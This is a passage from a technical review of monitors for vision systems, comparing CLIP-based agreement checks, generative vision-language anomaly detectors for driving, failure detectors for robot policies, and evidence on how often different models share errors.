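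To catch that kind of mistake, the monitor has to predict the classifier's ordinary errors. Most recent work on error prediction again concerns CLIP's own answers. *ViLU* (2025) reports that MCM's score predicts CLIP's errors poorly where CLIP is weak. On a set of satellite images where CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64. *FailSAE* (2026) describes a trained predictor that also identifies whether CLIP's errors came from a familiar image, an unfamiliar one or an attack. That distinction would be useful in a monitor, because an operator might respond to an attack differently from an ordinary mistake.

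Text may not be the best basis for predicting errors. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) gives the example of "dog" and "seaplane", which CLIP's image embeddings separate better than its text embeddings do. Where labelled pictures are available, comparing the new image with them could add information that the class names lack.

The agreement check is the most direct way to look for a separate classifier's errors, but it can raise many false alarms. Ming and colleagues report that a large CLIP model was right on 73.3% of ImageNet pictures when it used text alone, and that a classifier trained on its image features was right on 84.1%. Suppose CLIP with text monitors that classifier and raises an alarm whenever their labels differ. On at least 10.8% of all pictures, the classifier is right and CLIP is wrong, so the alarm is false. The classifier is wrong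 on 15.9% of pictures, so even if the monitor caught every mistake, at most about six in ten alarms would be correct.

CLIP can also help explain a separate classifier's errors after the fact. In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023), ChatGPT suggests unusual backgrounds for each class, and CLIP picks the one that best fits each picture the classifier got wrong. The most frequent choices show which backgrounds are associated with its mistakes. This can help in choosing new training pictures to collect, but it does not flag problems while the classifier is running. Defect detectors such as WinCLIP run on new images, but they look for flaws in manufactured objects and do not check another model's answers.

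## Does it work on whole scenes, driving and robots?

An agreement check is simplest when the primary system gives one answer per image. An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes and a robot policy returns a stream of movements, so there is no single label to compare. A system can also fail when every object is labelled correctly. For example, a detector may correctly label a truck and the traffic lights it is carrying, but a car that obeys those lights is making a mistake. Other failures only become visible over time, as when a robot arm switches back and forth between two plans until it hits something.

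### Objects that do not belong together

An early approach ignores the image and checks whether the detector's labels make sense together. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, trained a language model called SCENE-BERT on lists of objects that appear together in photographs. It checks a scene in three steps:

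1. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and turns each detected object into a "word" that combines its category with its grid cell. The 80 categories of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, give a vocabulary of 720 words.
2. It hides one word at a time and estimates how well that word fits the others. The model learned this by filling in gaps in the lists.
3. It takes the lowest of these estimates as the score for the whole scene, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

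If a detector reports a sink, an oven and a bear, the bear should lower the score. The language model learns from labels alone, so it can monitor any detector that uses the same categories.

Yin and colleagues attacked two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, by changing an object's label, adding a nonexistent object or hiding a real one. They compared SCENE-BERT with Feature Squeeze, which smooths the image, reduces the number of colours and measures how much the detector's answer changes. The table gives AUROCs, with SCENE-BERT first in each cell. VOC is an older dataset with 20 categories.

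| Dataset and detector | Changed label | Added object | Hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 vs 0.53 | 0.88 vs 0.52 | 0.74 vs 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 vs 0.77 | 0.90 vs 0.79 | 0.74 vs 0.75 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 vs 0.60 | 0.85 vs 0.60 | 0.55 vs 0.74 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 vs 0.66 | 0.88 vs 0.67 | 0.55 vs 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT performs close to chance when an attack hides an object in a COCO image. These images contain 7.7 objects on average, and a street scene is still plausible with one pedestrian missing. SCEME, an earlier method by the same group, reached 0.95 for hidden objects on VOC, compared with 0.74 for SCENE-BERT. SCEME uses the detector's internal image features, which suggests that a hidden object leaves traces in the image that are missing from the list of labels. But SCEME works only with Faster R-CNN.

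SCENE-BERT also misses wrong labels that fit the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such mistakes do less harm. That is reasonable for a bus and a car, but less so when one road sign is mistaken for another. SCENE-BERT could catch that mistake if the detector also labelled things like stop lines, which show which sign belongs there.

A natural improvement would be to cut out each detected object and have CLIP compare it with its label. This could catch the mislabelled bus but not hidden objects, which have no box to cut out. Published monitors of this kind are hard to find. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes CLIP-based detection of unfamiliar inputs as largely confined to images with a single label. Miyai and colleagues note that locating the anomaly is common in CLIP-based factory inspection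 but is not part of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

There is also some reason to doubt that CLIP would do the job well. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Foils*, tested image regions that are supposed to explain why CLIP matches a picture with a class. They looked at regions that overlapped the right object and favoured its class over the average alternative. Between 41% and 65% of these regions did not favour that class over the strongest alternative. The evidence is indirect because the regions were explanations, not separate crops. It is still relevant because an agreement check also depends on the strongest alternative.

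### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Later researchers applied SCENE-BERT's idea to large language models, which have broader knowledge, by giving them lists of detected objects. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) object that a list leaves out most of the picture, so they show the picture itself to a generative vision-language model. They define a semantic anomaly as a scene in which two objects are related in a way that the context does not allow. For example, traffic lights and trucks are both normal on a road, but a traffic light carried on a truck is not.

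SAVANT, a method by Brusnicki and colleagues, first prompts the model to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. It then gives the model the image again with these descriptions and prompts it to decide whether the scene is anomalous. This raised recall, the share of anomalies caught, by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts. Five queries per image are slow, so the researchers used SAVANT to label 9,640 driving images and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them to answer in one step.

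The smaller model caught 90.8% of the anomalies in real driving images and was 93.8% accurate overall. Half of the test images were normal, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, a car that checked one image a second would raise about 115 false alarms an hour. Ordinary roads might produce fewer, because the test images come from a collection of unusual cases. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because another model drafted the labels and the people who corrected them may have missed some of its mistakes.

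Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to make such a monitor fast enough for a car. It would run once or twice a second alongside the driving software and hand control to a fail-safe system when it detected a hazard. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds, using a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on a high-end consumer graphics card.

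Accuracy is the larger problem. On video from the British hazard perception test, the monitor caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal samples, so only 38% of its alarms were right. Runwal and colleagues aimed for at least 80% and report 82.8%, but that figure comes from a test on still images in which the monitor caught 47% of the road damage. Flagging every image in that test would have scored 79%, because that share of the images showed damage.

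Tests on still images can also miss failures on video. On still images, one method of compressing the model to 4 bits per weight worked as well as milder compression, but on video the 4-bit model caught only 10.6% of hazards.

### Comparing the scene with what the car did

A scene can be unusual without being dangerous. If a billboard shows a stop sign, a car is right to drive on, and an alarm would be a nuisance. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the car's action together with the scene, in effect checking whether the two agree.

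A generative model takes a 2.5-second video clip that ends before the outcome and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor compares this prediction with the car's estimated motion. If the model predicted that the car should continue past the billboard but the car stopped, the monitor flags the mismatch. The comparison treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so it cannot detect when a car should have slowed down but did not.

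Adejumo and colleagues tested this on 235 clips made with a video generator. For comparison, they gave the same model each whole video and asked directly for a verdict.

| | Direct verdict | Expected action compared with actual motion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Wrong actions caught | 53.6% | 77.3% |
| Correct actions flagged | 7.2% | 12.0% |

The gain may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers chose the prompt by testing more than 30 wordings on the same clips. The average also combines types of mistake that the monitor caught at very different rates. In a variant where people chose the cut-off point for each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

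The check took a median of 46.9 seconds in that variant, even on a data-centre chip, which is far too slow to stop a car from making the mistake. It could still help engineers search a fleet's recordings, which may contain early signs of software problems. Adejumo and colleagues mention one such problem, a recall of 3,791 vehicles whose software might drive them onto flooded roads.

None of these driving studies documents a monitor in use on public roads. Runwal and colleagues plan a trial on a test vehicle next, and Adejumo and colleagues have not tried intervening in a drive. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses real driving cases, but its evaluation is qualitative.

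### When a robot is failing

Robots offer better evidence about monitoring over time, because researchers can run the same task repeatedly and record whether it succeeds. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies, which plan movements by gradually refining random noise. Sentinel has one detector for failures where the policy behaves erratically and another for failures where it steadily does something that will never complete the task.

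The detector for erratic behaviour, STAC, compares successive plans. In one task the policy plans 16 steps, carries out 4 and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap for 12 steps. When things are going well, the overlapping parts should be similar. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

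$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plans}_i, \text{new plans}_i).$$

Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs, the same kind of threshold that VLAD uses.

To detect failures in which the robot moves steadily but doesn't accomplish its task, Sentinel gives a generative model such as GPT-4o the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes questions about the video, answers them and decides whether the robot is failing.

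In the Close Box task, two simulated robot arms fold down the lids of a box. Changing the size of the box lowered the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%, which gave the monitors both successes and failures to sort out in unfamiliar conditions. Agia and colleagues tested these monitors, among others:

| Monitor | Failures caught, rescaled box | Successes flagged, rescaled box | Successes flagged, usual box |
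|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image embeddings | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| ResNet image embeddings | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, latest image only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, video | 69% | 5% | 11% |
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The CLIP monitor compares camera images with those from successful runs and uses no text. It seems excellent when the box stays the same size, but it flags every run when the size changes. It detects that the scene looks different, which is a poor indicator of whether the robot is handling the task. An ordinary ResNet has the same problem, so the weakness comes from measuring visual unfamiliarity, not from CLIP in particular.

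GPT-4o did no better with a single image, because it could not tell whether the lids were closed or how they had started, and it declared a failure once the time limit had passed. Video helped a lot here, but how much it helped depended on the model and the task. When the robots had to cover a box with a blanket, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of successes as failures even with video, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16%. On Close Box, Claude flagged 65% and GPT-4o 9%. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but an operator would still need to test a model on the task before relying on it.

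Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. The next table shows the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes wrongly flagged. The Push Chair task used a real robot and only 20 runs.

| Task and main type of failure | STAC | Video questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Close Box, no progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
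| Cover Object, no progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The combination catches the most failures in every row, but it is more accurate than the better single detector in only one, Close Box failures without progress. For erratic Close Box failures, accuracy falls from 96% with STAC alone to 91% with the combination. On Push Chair, adding STAC to the video questions catches one more failure and adds one false alarm. The combination makes sense mainly when a missed failure is worse than an unnecessary stop, or when nobody knows which kind of failure to expect.

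### Choosing between CLIP and a generative model

These results are not a fair comparison of contrastive and generative monitors, because GPT-4o had a description of the task and the CLIP monitor did not. The two kinds also suit different checks. VLAD ignores the order of the frames, so it would struggle to tell closing a box from opening one. A generative model can consider the order, and it can be asked about a relation without a list of labels.

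The more flexible generative models are much slower. ViLAS checks a sign in a few milliseconds, while GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a question about a robot video. A contrastive monitor also has an adjustable threshold, which a generative monitor that answers only "ok" or "failure" lacks. The builder of a generative monitor can instead use the probabilities of the two answers or, as Runwal and colleagues suggest, wait for several alarms in a row. For a car or a robot arm, it makes sense to use fast scores for urgent problems and a generative model for problems that develop over many seconds. Sentinel does this, but it computes its fast score from the robot's plans, without an image-text model.

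### Using the policy's own activations

Several monitors from 2026 do without the second model. They check vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small detector can learn to recognise problems from activations, the internal numbers the policy computes as it runs.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. Their probe is a single weighted sum, trained only on successful runs. The training labels come from the clock: a quarter of the way through a successful run, three quarters of the task remains. With $\hat\zeta_t$ for the probe's estimate at time $t$ and $\mu$ for the average length of a successful run, the alarm score is

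$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

If the task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. A slow but otherwise fine run can also raise an alarm.

The main comparison used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. Robometer is a separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from robot video. SAFE is an earlier detector that uses the policy's activations and learns from labelled successes and failures.

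| Monitor | Trained on this policy's failures | AUROC | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Average point of first alarm | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 64% | 60% of the run | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, recurrent version | Yes | 0.92 | 72% | 53% | 0.18 ms |
| SAFE, simple version | Yes | 0.93 | 77% | 75% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer | No | 0.78 | 33% | 67% | 550 ms |
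| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.92 | 72% | 56% | 550 ms |

The alarm times are only roughly comparable, because the researchers set SAFE's thresholds differently from the others'. Still, the separate model has no clear advantage that would justify the extra time and data it needs. Fine-tuned Robometer is slightly more accurate than the progress probe, but it takes about 20,000 times as long and needs examples of failure. Recurrent SAFE needs the same kind of examples, matches Robometer's accuracy and raises alarms a little earlier.

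A detector of unfamiliar camera images also did well in these tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. On tasks missing from its training data, its AUROC fell to 0.67, while the progress probe's stayed at 0.90. This fits the Close Box result, where monitors that reacted to a new appearance could not detect whether the robot was failing.

The advantage is less clear on a real robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each moment of 120 runs across six tasks and report average AUROCs of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.75 for fine-tuned Robometer. But their scores for the six tasks average 0.72 and 0.70, and another detector that uses the policy's activations averages 0.76. The probe's lowest score was 0.26, on a task where the robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling them. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small a visual change to affect the activations much.

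Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, also found that activations worked better than a separate model. Their detector learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest alarm score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs, so the detector has to learn for itself when a run goes wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, was 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for a generative model that answered questions about the video. Each check took 0.001 seconds, while the generative model took 2.3 seconds.

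The comparison puts the generative model at some disadvantage because it had no training on failures. Park and colleagues also counted a run as flagged if the model classified any frame as a failure, so one mistake was enough for a false alarm. Requiring several flagged frames in a row might have narrowed the gap.

STAC has performed worse on these newer policies. Its balanced accuracy was between 49% and 67% in Park and colleagues' simulations, and Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. Park and colleagues sampled only 10 plans per step to limit computation, whereas Sentinel used at least 32, which may explain part of the drop.

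A probe now looks like the better first choice for catching ordinary failures if the operator has access to the policy's activations and a set of successful runs. A separate model is still useful when the operator can't inspect the policy. It may also catch mistakes that a probe shares with the policy. For example, if the policy confuses two spoons, its activations could show steady progress towards picking up the wrong one. Neither team tested attacks that alter the camera image, and an attack that changes the policy's activations also changes the probe's input.

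## What does language add beyond a second look at the pixels?

People who build these monitors tend to credit text for their success. Mumcu and Yilmaz write that the class labels give ViLAS "orthogonal information", which attacks on the pixels usually leave alone. Villani and colleagues likewise credit Multi-Shield's results to its combination of images and text. But adding CLIP to a vision system changes several things at once, and any of them might explain why the pair catches attacks:

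- The label text carries meaning.
- The operator can add a new label by writing it down.
- The monitor learned from different data with a different training objective, so it may make different mistakes.
- The monitor is a second network, often with another architecture, and an attack built for one network often fails on another.

Different training and a different architecture do not require language. An ordinary image classifier could supply both.

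### The text is the same for every image

Label text cannot contain information about a particular image, because it is the same for every image. For a fixed list of signs, the text encoder produces one vector $v_k$ for each name, and the monitor's score for sign $k$ is $u(x)\cdot v_k$, where $u(x)$ is the image embedding. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes $w_k\cdot u(x) + b_k$, with weights learned from labelled pictures. The monitor is therefore an image classifier whose last layer came from a text encoder. An attacker who changes pixels cannot alter the text vectors or an ordinary classifier's weights, so an attack on either system works by changing $u(x)$.

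So "orthogonal information" is a misleading description. Text could still help in other ways. It supplies a last layer without labelled pictures, and training on captions may produce an image encoder that is harder to fool or makes unusual mistakes. Experiments can test these claims about convenience and training.

ViLAS is weak evidence for the value of language because its text encoder only had to handle 43 sign names, so in use it amounts to a table of 43 vectors. CLIP has learned from far more text, yet it averaged an AUROC of 0.43 in the same role, and 0.44 after Mumcu and Yilmaz fine-tuned it on the sign photographs. The CLIP test is also flawed, because CLIP classifies German signs poorly and the published formula applies no logit scale to its similarities. Without that scale, CLIP's probabilities are nearly flat, so the alarm score mostly measures the classifier's confidence. That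 might explain why CLIP scored 0.94 for PGD attacks on ResNet152 and 0.13 for light attacks on the same classifier.

The freedom to add labels is a more solid advantage, though an agreement check hardly uses it. A sign classifier cannot answer with a new sign until someone has trained it on labelled pictures of that sign, and the same pictures could train an image-only monitor. Text helps more when the monitor has to recognise things outside the listed classes. For example, NegLabel's extra words help CLIP flag unfamiliar images without anyone collecting pictures for those words. Using text can lower accuracy on the listed classes, as in Ming and colleagues' comparison of a large CLIP model using text with one using a trained last layer.

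### The arithmetic of agreement

Consider the simplest agreement check, which raises an alarm whenever the two models choose different labels. It misses an error only if both models choose the same wrong label:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{monitor wrong} \mid \text{primary wrong}) \times P(\text{same label} \mid \text{both wrong}).$$

Suppose there are 100 classes and the monitor is wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent of the primary system's and spread evenly over the 99 wrong labels, the check misses 0.20 × 1/99, or about 0.2%, of the primary system's errors. But it also flags 20% of the primary system's correct answers, because the two disagree whenever only the monitor is wrong.

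The next table varies these assumptions. The last row assumes that the primary system is wrong on 5% of images.

| The monitor's errors | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 20% of the time, independent, 100 classes | 0.2% | 20% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, independent, 100 classes | 0.1% | 10% |
| Wrong 20% of the time, independent, 10 classes | 2.2% | 20% |
| Wrong 20% of the time, and half of the joint errors fall on the same lookalike class | 10% | 20% |
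| Wrong 20% of the time, including the same wrong label on half of the primary system's errors | 50% | 18% |

False alarms depend mainly on the monitor's accuracy, while the number of missed errors depends mostly on how often both models make the same mistake. A mediocre monitor that makes different mistakes from the primary system can catch nearly all of that system's errors and still raise too many false alarms. In the first row, if the primary system is wrong on 5% of images, only about one alarm in five is correct.

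The same arithmetic applies to attacks, except that the attacker creates the errors. If an attack transfers to the monitor but pushes it towards a different wrong label, the monitor and the vision system still disagree. This simple check fails only when the attack pushes both to the same wrong label, so it can tolerate a fair amount of transfer.

Real errors are far from independent. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the 50,000 validation images and found 1,892 that all 66 got wrong. If each classifier had erred independently on a fifth of the images, there would almost certainly be no such images.

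But many of these were errors in the labels rather than the models. Human annotators had settled the correct label for 1,833 of them, and ImageNet's original label was wrong for 61%. Only 204 had a correct label and showed a single labelled object, yet every model still got them wrong. Studies that score models against the original labels will therefore overstate how many mistakes the models share. If two models both correctly name what is in a mislabelled picture, an agreement check is correct not to flag it.

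### Two networks of the same design

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested a setup in which the primary system and the monitor's image encoder are both ResNet50. The table shows the results beside their AUROCs for the other classifiers. ResNet152 is a deeper relative of ResNet50, while VGG16, InceptionV3 and the vision transformer have quite different designs.

| Attack | VGG16, InceptionV3 and vision transformer | ResNet152 | ResNet50 |
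|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Patch | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Light | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Mumcu and Yilmaz argue that the three results above 0.80 show that the text encoder provides robustness. The PGD result is hard to reconcile with that claim. The monitor uses the same kind of text encoder and the same 43 names in every column, and the main difference between columns is the classifier. If text exposed PGD, it should also have done so when the classifier was a ResNet50. Instead, the attacked images usually produced less disagreement than clean ones, presumably because the attack pushed both networks towards the same wrong sign.

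Training the image encoder jointly with the text encoder changed the image encoder, so the monitor was not simply a copy of the classifier. This may have helped against the other attacks. But the results in the table can also be explained without text, by how much each attack depends on the classifier's gradient. Sharing an architecture ruined detection of PGD, which takes many steps along that gradient, and moderately worsened detection of FGSM, which takes one. It made little or no difference for the patch and light attacks, which probably depend less on the details of one network's gradient.

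Pairing two separately trained ResNet50 classifiers, with no text encoder, would show which explanation is right, but Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test such a pair.

An older experiment shows that two image classifiers can expose attacks without any text. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, trained VGG16 and ResNet50 to about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attacked one of the two, chosen at random for each image, and gave both models' class probabilities to a small detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 for four gradient-based attacks, including 0.91 for DeepFool.

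The two networks were trained on the same pictures and labels, so architecture was the main difference between them. But the detector was trained on attacked images, which VLAD and ViLAS do not need. The researchers also strengthened each attack only until it fooled its target. An attack that barely crosses one network's decision boundary is unlikely to fool another network, so the test favoured this kind of detector. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) describes another defence of this type, in which the second image classifier has deliberately different decision boundaries.

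### Captions compared with a single distance

A4D, the detector that compares an image with ten captions about damage, offers a more direct comparison, because its designers also tried CLIP's image embeddings without captions. The baseline that Krakover and colleagues tried measures how far a new embedding lies from the point towards which stronger attacks push embeddings. The table gives AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet:

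| Attack | Distance only | Captions, DeiT-Small | Captions, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| PGD | 0.892 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| AutoAttack | 0.878 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| BIM | 0.824 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.663 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| DeepFool | 0.668 | 0.786 | 0.635 |
| Square | 0.854 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.925 | 0.850 |

The captions seem to help, but it is unclear by how much, because the main paper does not name the classifier under attack when the distance baseline was tested. If it was DeiT-Small, the captions added 11 points on average. If it was ConvNeXt-Tiny, they added three, and the distance baseline did slightly better against FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

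Even with the same classifier, the comparison would not isolate the effect of language. The baseline uses one reference point, whereas A4D combines ten captions chosen for their performance on a validation set. A fairer baseline would use ten reference directions taken from images and chosen the same way. A caption's meaning is a poor guide to how well it detects attacks, so the captions may help mainly by supplying directions in CLIP's embedding space, some of which happen to separate attacked images from clean ones.

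### Which models make different mistakes?

If agreement checks depend on the two models making different errors, we need to know what makes errors differ. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 models on ImageNet. They paired each model with a reference ResNet-50 and measured how often exactly one of the two was right. This happened least when the second model was another training run of ResNet-50. It became more common as they changed the settings, the architecture, the training objective and finally the dataset.

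This measure partly reflects accuracy, because a bad model disagrees with a good one often. Error consistency corrects for that. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c$ be the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}, \qquad c_0 = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

where $c_0$ is the value of $c$ expected from independent errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same images.

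The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's accuracies and disagreement rates, taking ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.2%. ALIGN is an image-text model similar to CLIP. SimCLR learns by matching altered copies of the same picture. JFT is Google's large private collection of labelled images.

| Second model | Main training data | Accuracy | Error consistency with ResNet-50 | ResNet-50's errors it gets right | ResNet-50's correct answers it gets wrong |
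|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 76.2% | 0.77 | 18% | 6% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, mostly without labels | 75.6% | 0.65 | 26% | 9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet, labels | 74.6% | 0.60 | 27% | 11% |
| Large CLIP, zero-shot | Web images, captions | 76.6% | 0.41 | 46% | 14% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Web images, captions | 75.5% | 0.37 | 47% | 16% |
| Small CLIP, zero-shot | Web images, captions | 63.3% | 0.38 | 29% | 26% |
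| BiT, using its JFT classes | JFT, labels | 65.6% | 0.34 | 35% | 25% |
| Large CLIP with a trained last layer | Web images, captions | 85.0% | 0.48 | 53% | 5% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-H/14) | JFT, labels | 88.3% | 0.45 | 60% | 3% |

The last two columns describe an agreement check with ResNet-50 as the primary system. The check catches an error when only the second model is right and raises a false alarm when only ResNet-50 is right. When both are wrong, the result depends on whether they chose the same label, which these figures do not show.

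CLIP and ALIGN make unusually different mistakes, which supports using them as monitors. A large CLIP model gets 46% of ResNet-50's errors right, compared with 27% for a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet images as ResNet-50. But BiT, an image classifier with no text encoder, is at least as different from ResNet-50 as a small CLIP model of similar accuracy. BiT correctly classifies more of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and misclassifies slightly fewer of those it gets right. The larger models show the same pattern, with a vision transformer trained on JFT ahead of CLIP. Part of each gap comes from the image-only model's higher accuracy. Still, these comparisons give no sign that captions produce more independent errors than a large separate collection of labelled images does.

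The zero-shot CLIP and ALIGN models and BiT are also alike in that none of them trained on ImageNet's labels. Their error consistency with ResNet-50 is between 0.34 and 0.41, while the large CLIP model with a trained last layer reaches 0.48. Some of the errors that models share may be learned from ImageNet's labels. Text makes it easy to avoid those labels, but BiT didn't need them either, because the researchers simply matched its JFT classes to ImageNet's.

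These comparisons cover ordinary mistakes on one dataset, with one reference model and no attacks. Even the most different pairs of models make errors that are far from independent. The large CLIP model is wrong on 23% of all images but on 54% of those that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Mislabelled images account for some of this overlap.

The differences between two models' errors can also follow a pattern. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a small CLIP model did relatively well on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did relatively well on nature. A CLIP monitor checking a wildlife classifier might therefore raise more false alarms than its overall accuracy suggests.

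### Errors that resemble people's

The missing quantity is how often two models choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures this between models and people, under the name misclassification agreement, using pictures with distortions such as blur and low contrast. Image-text models had the most consistently human-like errors across moderate and strong distortions, though no model matched people as well as people matched each other.

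Human-like errors would be useful in a monitor because an adversarial example fools the classifier without changing a person's answer. A monitor that fails only where people fail would therefore rarely share the classifier's mistake. But a model that responds like people to blurred images may not do so with attacked ones.

The ranking of models is also uncertain. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method again came closest to people, but the confidence intervals were wide and each model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. The models' errors are also still some way from matching people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between models and people of only 0.15 to 0.45.

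Other work compares the models' internal representations instead of their answers. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that whether two models' similarity stays consistent across datasets depends more on their training objective than on their architecture or size. This gives some support to the idea that CLIP's objective makes it different. But Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that similarity between representations was a poor guide to whether two models failed on the same images, which is what matters for a monitor.

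Any independence a monitor has from the model it checks may also shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 language models and reports that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This trend may not hold for vision models, but it is a reason to measure the overlap in their errors again after replacing either model.

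### Data or captions?

A monitor also has to keep working when images look unusual, and CLIP is good at that. CLIP loses about six points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, compared with about 12 for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

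They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the unusual images minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary ImageNet score:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{unusual}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ comes from a fit to many standard ImageNet models. Without this correction, any improvement in ordinary accuracy would look like robustness.

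In their most controlled experiment, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained the same image network on these pictures, either with the captions and CLIP's loss or with ordinary class labels. The two versions were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

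In another experiment, Fang and colleagues nearly removed language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust, a collection of about 15 million Flickr pictures. They started with a SimCLR model trained on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions.

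Neither the wording of prompts, tested in over a hundred variations, nor contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone explained CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the variety of the training images. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied web images without labelling each one by hand.

This is good evidence against captions as the direct cause, but the controlled models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, and captions might matter more at a larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question. Fang and colleagues also tested only natural changes, such as sketches, new backgrounds and unusual viewpoints, so their results do not show why CLIP resists an attack made for another network.

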